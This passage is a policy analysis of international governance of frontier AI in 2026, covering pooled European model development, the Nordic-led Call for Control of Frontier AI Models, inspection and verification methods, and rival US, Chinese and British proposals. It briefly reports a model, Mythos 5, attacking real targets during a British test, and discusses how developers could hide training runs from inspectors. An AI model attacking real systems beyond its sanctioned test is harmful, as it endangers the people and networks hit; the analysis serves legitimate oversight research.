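The June directive strengthened the case for a proposal made in November 2025 by seven research institutions, including Mila and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that mid-sized economies could pool their resources to build competitive models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%, a third of China's. Without pooling, mid-sized economies would have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind.

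The case for feasibility has three parts. Europe's existing and planned public AI computing centres amount to more than €20 billion of capacity. Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral have come close to the frontier at much lower cost. And 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people such as a French researcher who has lived in California for ten years and has no plans to return.

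Until recently, developers had to train a frontier model in one place, and no European site has enough electricity. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. A few countries could start, and more could join later. Sweden, for instance, could contribute low-carbon power, while others contribute chips or data. Members would have guaranteed access to the model and a say in how it is trained and overseen. Countries that only have access to somebody else's model have no such say. Europe, for example, could briefly use Mythos 5 but had no influence over its training, and the model later attacked real targets in a British test in July.

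Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and they expect a large gap to remain through 2030. They also acknowledge that distributed training lets countries combine their existing chips but doesn't add any, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.

### Author's illustration: how much computing power would a shared model need?

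This example assumes that of every 100 units of the world's AI computing power, 75 are in the United States, 15 in China, 5 in the EU and 5 elsewhere. If five American developers split the American share equally, and each uses a fifth of its 15 units for its largest training run, a rival needs 3 units to match that run.

| Who pools | Units available | Share needed for one run | Share needed if distribution wastes a fifth |
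|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 5 | 60% | 75% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 10 | 30% | 38% |

The EU could just about do this if its hospitals, universities and companies gave up most of the chips they use now. A wider group could do it more easily. But if American computing power tripled while the EU's only doubled, and American developers kept the same proportions, the run would need 90% of the EU's computing power even with no waste. The members would also need chips for experiments before a large run and for running the finished model for their citizens.

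### Objections and cheaper alternatives

Money is an obvious difficulty, because the €20 billion covers several years of European plans, while the large American technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2026 alone. A partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American designers, so the US government could still obstruct it with export controls. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs.

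Joint projects are also slow. Airbus shows that European countries can build something together that none of them could have built alone, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003, more than 30 years after it was founded. If the members of an AI partnership took three years to agree on where to base it, they would start several generations of models behind.

Another frontier developer might also make the competition more dangerous, because governments that had spent €20 billion to catch up would find it hard to delay a release. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that a group of democracies would care more about trustworthy systems than speed, though they accept that a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

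Cheaper options would give up some of the independence. Lionel Tarassenko, a British engineer and member of the House of Lords, argued in June that the Alan Turing Institute could train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model might serve schools and hospitals well enough if American models became unavailable, but it probably wouldn't match Mythos at finding software flaws. The minister promised only to look into it.

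The British government prefers to build technologies that others cannot do without. It is investing £500 million in AI companies and £1.1 billion in a plan for AI hardware. American developers do not yet rely on British chips, but if they did, Britain would have something to bargain with the next time the United States restricted a model. Meanwhile, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that the country would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

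Joint testing costs far less than building a model and would still be useful if the members later decided to build one. But a shared testing team needs models to test. If a partnership built its own frontier model, its members would have to decide whether countries such as Kenya or Indonesia could use it, and on what terms.

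## Whether to create an international body, and who should belong

Most governments will never build a frontier model, alone or with partners, but they can still try to agree on rules for the countries and companies that do. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, asked states to consider creating an international institution for this purpose. The United States rejects any global regulator, China has proposed an organisation of its own, and Britain hopes to broker common standards.

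### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific capacity and evaluations it can trust.
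- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The word "mandatory" is odd in a demand on companies, because a company can drop a test it has imposed on itself and only a law can make the test compulsory. The third demand is also mildly worded. An institution that "enables" verification may leave inspections to others, and one that "convenes" states cannot stop a model. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories set no thresholds and that the Call is not binding.

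Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the Call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, which Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October, but attending did not mean endorsing the Call.

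The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch, so only five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories. The signatories also have few frontier developers to offer for inspection.

Some critics think the Call focuses on the wrong problem. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

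This argument is strong for American developers, which both governments can reach, but weaker for a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights and has no office in Europe or America. States can also adopt treaties quickly if the treaties require little. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states took five months to adopt a convention that requires them to notify one another of such accidents. A treaty that lets foreigners inspect a company's data centre would take longer.

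### What the institution would need to know

Each of the three jobs depends on information that somebody else holds.

| Job | Information needed | Who holds it | What outsiders can check today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Which test methods work, how often they fail, what has gone wrong in use | Institutes, developers, standards bodies | Published methods, by trying them on downloadable models |
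| Verify compliance | Where large training runs happen, which tests developers ran, how well safeguards hold | Developers, data centre owners, chip makers, a few governments | The size of large sites; some chip sales; test records that a developer opens |
| Convene states | Whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold | The developer, then any institute with access | Released models, by testing them; internal models, hardly at all |

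Standards are the easiest place to start, because a new body could take over existing drafts, including the Network's guidance on testing. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing their risks, Xinhua reported. To keep its standards current, the body would still need regular reports of incidents and failed tests, most of which belong to companies. It would also have to decide whether its standards are binding. If they are only advisory, governments can make them binding by copying them into national law, as many have done with nuclear safety standards.

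### How inspectors could verify an agreement

If states agreed that developers must test every frontier model before using it, inspectors would have to verify that a developer had declared all its large models, had tested them, and had not then used a different version from the one it tested. Inspectors have four main kinds of evidence.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate their size from satellite images and building permits, and power companies know how much electricity each one uses. But satellite images do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

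Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so a register of serial numbers and buyers could show roughly how much computing power each country has. Smugglers would try to keep chips off the register. Companies can also rent chips abroad, so inspectors would need to know who uses each chip as well as who owns it.

**Test records.** A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to the inspectors on the day of the test. The inspectors later compute the code again from the model in use, and if the two match, the developer is running the model it tested. The code reveals nothing about the weights. The method cannot show that the test was any good, and because developers update their models often, it would also need a rule about which changes require a new test.

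On-site inspectors could read training logs, interview engineers and repeat a sample of the tests without removing the model weights. Institutes already do some of this remotely with developers that volunteer. Developers would worry about trade secrets, and governments would worry about what foreign inspectors might learn about their military work. Letting employees report violations confidentially would help where inspectors have no access.

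No state has agreed to let an international body do any of this for AI. Detecting violations would not be enough on its own, because a state has reason to comply only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it gains by cheating.

### Author's illustration: which training runs could inspectors see?

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, a developer gets 40% of this in practice, and a training run lasts 100 days. Each chip then contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. With cooling and other equipment, it draws 1.4 kilowatts.

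| Training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, where the EU presumes "systemic risk" | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 operations, a hypothetical frontier run | About 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| The same ability three years later, if better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds each year | About 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |

A site that draws 200 megawatts uses as much electricity as more than 150,000 American homes, and inspectors would easily find it. A site that draws 4 or 7.5 megawatts could fit in a warehouse. On these assumptions, inspectors could monitor frontier developers but could easily miss a developer that reproduces the same ability three years later.

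A developer could also split the large run among 30 buildings with about 4,800 chips each, a possibility that distributed training makes harder to rule out. Inspectors who relied only on satellites would miss it. They would need the chip register to find that 145,000 chips were unaccounted for.

Verification would therefore do more to delay a dangerous ability than to prevent it permanently. A three-year delay could still be enough to repair vulnerable software or improve screening of DNA orders. An agreement meant to prevent the ability permanently would need inspections to become much more intrusive over time.

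### When to call states together

States could define a capability threshold by the computing power used in training, by a test result, or by something a model has done. Computing power is known before training ends, but it is a crude guide to ability. A test result is closer to what governments care about but comes later. If states wait until a model has broken into a real network, they will meet only after the damage has happened.

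If states had agreed to meet when a model could take over the Zero Energy network in AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra would have met the condition. They would have known because OpenAI chose to give AISI a version before release. If OpenAI had kept the model for internal use and told nobody, the meeting might never have taken place. An agreement of this kind must therefore require developers to run the test and report the result, including for models they do not plan to sell.

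With a low threshold, diplomats would meet over every new model and soon stop paying attention, while a very high one would leave them little time to act. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as models improve, since every leading model will eventually pass it.

The Call does not specify what states would do once they had met. They might share defences, ask a developer to delay a release or agree on tighter security for the model's weights. The Call is much less demanding than the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in which more than 300 prominent figures urged governments in September 2025 to agree on limits that would prevent unacceptable risks. A state can accept a duty to attend a meeting far more easily than a ban, which is probably why 20 countries backed the Call on its first day.

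### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, sets standards for nuclear safety and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States report how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's accounts.

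The comparison works in several respects. Both technologies depend on equipment that few companies can make, and their most advanced forms need large sites. Under the IAEA's bargain, countries accept inspection and receive help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as cancer treatment. The Call's signatories similarly want stronger oversight of AI "without widening the gap" in access to its benefits.

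The agency's history also shows the risk of relying on what states declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. States responded in 1997 with a stronger type of agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A body for AI that looked only at declared data centres would likewise miss secret ones.

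The comparison with nuclear inspections fails first because AI models are harder to count and classify than nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software does not reduce that amount, as it can reduce the computing power needed to train a capable model. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by how enriched the uranium is, but no similar measurement separates a model that repairs software from one that attacks it, because both tasks use the same skill.

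A more awkward difference is who would face inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI body with the same rule would exempt the two countries that build most frontier models. Without the exemption, it would ask more of the great powers than they have ever accepted for nuclear material.

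The United States proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined, whereas Støre and Stubb are trying to start an institution against the wishes of the leading country in AI. Even the IAEA cannot force a state to comply. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers have vetoes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

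The IAEA is therefore a better model for the institution's methods than for its powers. Like the IAEA's inspectors, the institution's inspectors could compare declarations with independent measurements and make routine visits that imply no wrongdoing, but they would have to work out for themselves what to count.

### The American case for national expertise

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that American representatives would legislate for the American people and other governments should do the same for theirs. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. In this view, governments should build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate by sharing what works.

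The case against an international regulator is stronger than Trump's phrase "globalist scheme of control" suggests. Voters can remove a government that blocks a useful medical model or lets a dangerous one through, but not an international regulator. A national institute can change a test in weeks without asking 190 others, and other countries do not have to repeat its mistakes. Sharing best practice has also produced results without a treaty. Much of the Network's guidance is based on the American centre's draft on benchmark tests.

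But accountability is a problem for the American position too. People in Kenya or Australia use American models and can be harmed by their faults, but they have no vote in American elections. A country also cannot build much expertise on frontier models that it is not allowed to test. On 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries not to recreate the whole technology supply chain at home. He instead offered "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). That day, American export controls still barred all foreigners from accessing Anthropic's two strongest models.

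Kratsios supports international dialogue as long as it does not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. That position allows for common test methods and incident warnings, but probably not for a body that can inspect an American company against the US government's wishes.

### A group of democracies

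At the G7 summit in Evian in June, company heads suggested a smaller group. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said agreement was growing on a forum where democratic countries could try to set standards. Lehane hoped this would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Lehane's account in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. Canada followed the summit with a ministerial meeting on 18 September.

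The G20 created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis. It has no treaty powers. Its members agree on standards, put them into their own laws and review one another's progress. The board also publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and regulators require those banks to hold more capital. A similar board for AI could list the developers whose failures would matter most and ask their home governments to supervise them more strictly.

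Members of a small group could share intelligence that they would never show to the whole UN, and they could begin without waiting for a treaty. If the United States joined, the group would include most of the important AI companies. The other members would have a reason to follow the security rules, because a country that ignored them could lose access.

But the proposal also serves the companies that made it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation to include structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips and components that excludes China, according to a source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Carney agreed that the United States could lead the coalition, according to the same article. Such a group would give American developers access to allied markets and protect them from their strongest foreign rivals. That doesn't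 make it a bad idea, but governments should also hear the case from people outside these companies.

Carney's comparison also fits a broader group better than one limited to democracies, because China belongs to the Financial Stability Board. The board's members include governments that distrust one another but all want to avoid a banking collapse. A group without China could set rules for the most capable American models but have no influence over the Chinese models that anyone can download a few months later.

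### A UN body open to all

Singapore signed the Call, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further. He told the General Assembly on 27 September that states should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards" (The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). He also said AI may need an institution to set technical standards, as other institutions do for other technologies. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore signed because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards must too (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

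In a framework convention, states first agree on principles and a place to negotiate, then add firm duties later in separate agreements. This lets reluctant states join early. On climate change, states adopted a convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, and emissions rose for most of the time in between. The approach worked much faster for the ozone layer, where states adopted a convention in 1985 and agreed two years later to cut the chemicals that were depleting it.

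AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers. But the chemical makers could sell substitutes, while a developer that gives up a frontier model has nothing equivalent to sell. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. A similar rule for AI would be hard to use against the United States, which designs most of the chips.

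A universal body would have the best claim to speak for the people AI affects, including those in countries with no say at the G7. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its proposal for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). But Guterres is near the end of his term, so a successor will have to persuade the member states, which have not yet renewed even the UN's yearly dialogue on AI beyond 2027.

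### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China did not sign the Call, but it does not share the American objection to a global framework. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government wanted to headquarter in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises cooperation on development and help for countries with less AI, along with common rules and standards.

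China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the world needed a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and that every country should be free to choose AI technology according to its needs and the market. He criticised "exclusive small circles", apparently meaning Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. Fu warned that such groups could split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, which would put global security at risk.

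Many developing countries have reason to listen, because they want affordable models and Chinese companies publish strong ones that anyone can download. The argument about split standards is also sound. A hospital that combines American and Chinese software would benefit from one way of testing both, and governments can warn each other of an incident more easily if they define incidents the same way.

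China's interests are as visible here as America's are in a coalition without China. Letting countries choose their technology freely helps Chinese companies sell abroad, and basing the organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over its staff and agenda. Consensus decisions would let any member, including China, block an inspection. Fu told technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight, but this falls well short of offering to let foreigners test unreleased Chinese models. States tempted to join could ask for such an offer first.

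### Britain as broker

Britain did not sign the Call at its launch, but it wants much of what the signatories want. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband asked for rigorous testing, for governments to see what companies are doing, and for stronger defences in case testing fails. He also said Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", including through its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham has since proposed the Manchester Compact for that presidency.

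Britain has something to offer each side. It hosted the first summit, where the United States and China signed the same text. Its institute has tested models from the leading American developers and can explain the results to other governments. The G20 includes the United States and China as well as India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers and require far fewer negotiators than one at the UN.

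A broker has to be able to disagree with both sides, and Britain is weak on this point. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain's institute works "hand in glove with the United States". In the same week, news broke that the White House had asked developers to delay giving the institute access to new models. A government that depends on Washington for access may hesitate to support a body that Washington opposes. China might also doubt that Britain would be an impartial host.

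Britain and Norway may yet bring their efforts together. In a statement of 12 November, published by the Cabinet Office, they agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other in international forums, standards and training. Britain could, for example, take the Call's proposals on incident reporting to the G20 and leave the harder question of an inspectorate to the UN.

### What is gained and risked by including China

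An international body's members determine how much of frontier AI development it can observe. The UN panel's estimate of where the largest AI computing clusters are gives a rough idea of how much a given group of members would cover.

| Members | Share of capacity in the 500 largest known clusters |
|---|---|
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% |
| China and everyone else except the United States | 25% |
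| The United States and everyone else except China | 85% |
| Every country | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, since no group would attract every country in its row. They also measure what a body could inspect if all its members agreed to inspections. The first signatories of the Call would account for less than 10%.

The last 15% matters because a state that stays outside affects how the others behave. American officials often justify speed by pointing to China. That justification would weaken if inspectors could report that Chinese developers were also testing their models, and reports on American developers would have the same effect in Beijing. China's membership would also bring in developers whose models many countries use and whose released weights cannot be withdrawn.

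The main risk of admitting China is that sensitive knowledge would spread, through shared tests of dangerous skills or through Chinese inspectors in American data centres. China might also use its vote to delay standards that its companies dislike, as other members might for their own companies. An invitation to China could drive out the United States, the Network's most important member, since the American centre gives countering "authoritarian influence" as one of its reasons for taking part.

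A country can take part in some of a body's work without joining all of it. An observer can attend and speak but not vote, and the members can ask it to leave when they discuss secret tests. Countries can also join working groups on particular topics. Chinese experts could help write a common incident report or test models for false medical advice, while only a smaller group worked on the biological weapons tests. The Network could begin with one such project with China's AI Safety and Development Association, without changing its list of ten members.

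China is unlikely to accept inspections under rules written while it was only an observer. Observer status and working groups would therefore work for standards and incident reports, but verification would eventually require China and the United States to be full members with equal duties.

### Companies and countries without frontier AI

Companies hold most of the information an institution would need. Ten companies signed the Paris Call (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), taking on commitments alongside states. Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new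 threats.

If companies had votes, the largest developers could use them to support standards that they already meet and that smaller rivals cannot afford. The International Labour Organization offers one way to limit their influence. Each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, so business takes part but cannot decide anything by itself. An AI body could limit companies further by giving them seats only in technical groups and requiring them to supply data and disclose what they would gain from a proposed standard.

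Countries without frontier AI or much computing power can still test models in languages that developers neglect, report incidents on their own territory, and inspect data centres that foreign companies build there. If they are left out, a developer could avoid the rules by moving its work to one of them. Kenya and Singapore already take part in the Network, and both signed the Call.

A body with nearly 200 members can become slow, though, and a majority made up of countries with no frontier developers might vote for burdens that fall entirely on others. The IAEA handles this with a board of 35. Thirteen seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, with every region represented, and the full membership elects the other 22. A similar AI board would guarantee seats for the United States and China and still leave most seats to everyone else. The United States might still refuse,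 since the other members could outvote it.

Working groups could start before governments decide whether to create an international body and who should belong. After the October meeting, experts from interested states were to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania's foreign minister offered such groups his country's experience with cyber threats and disinformation. The groups could draft a form for reporting incidents and try out a way of checking test records in countries that volunteer. The United States and China could use the form or the checking method without joining an institution.
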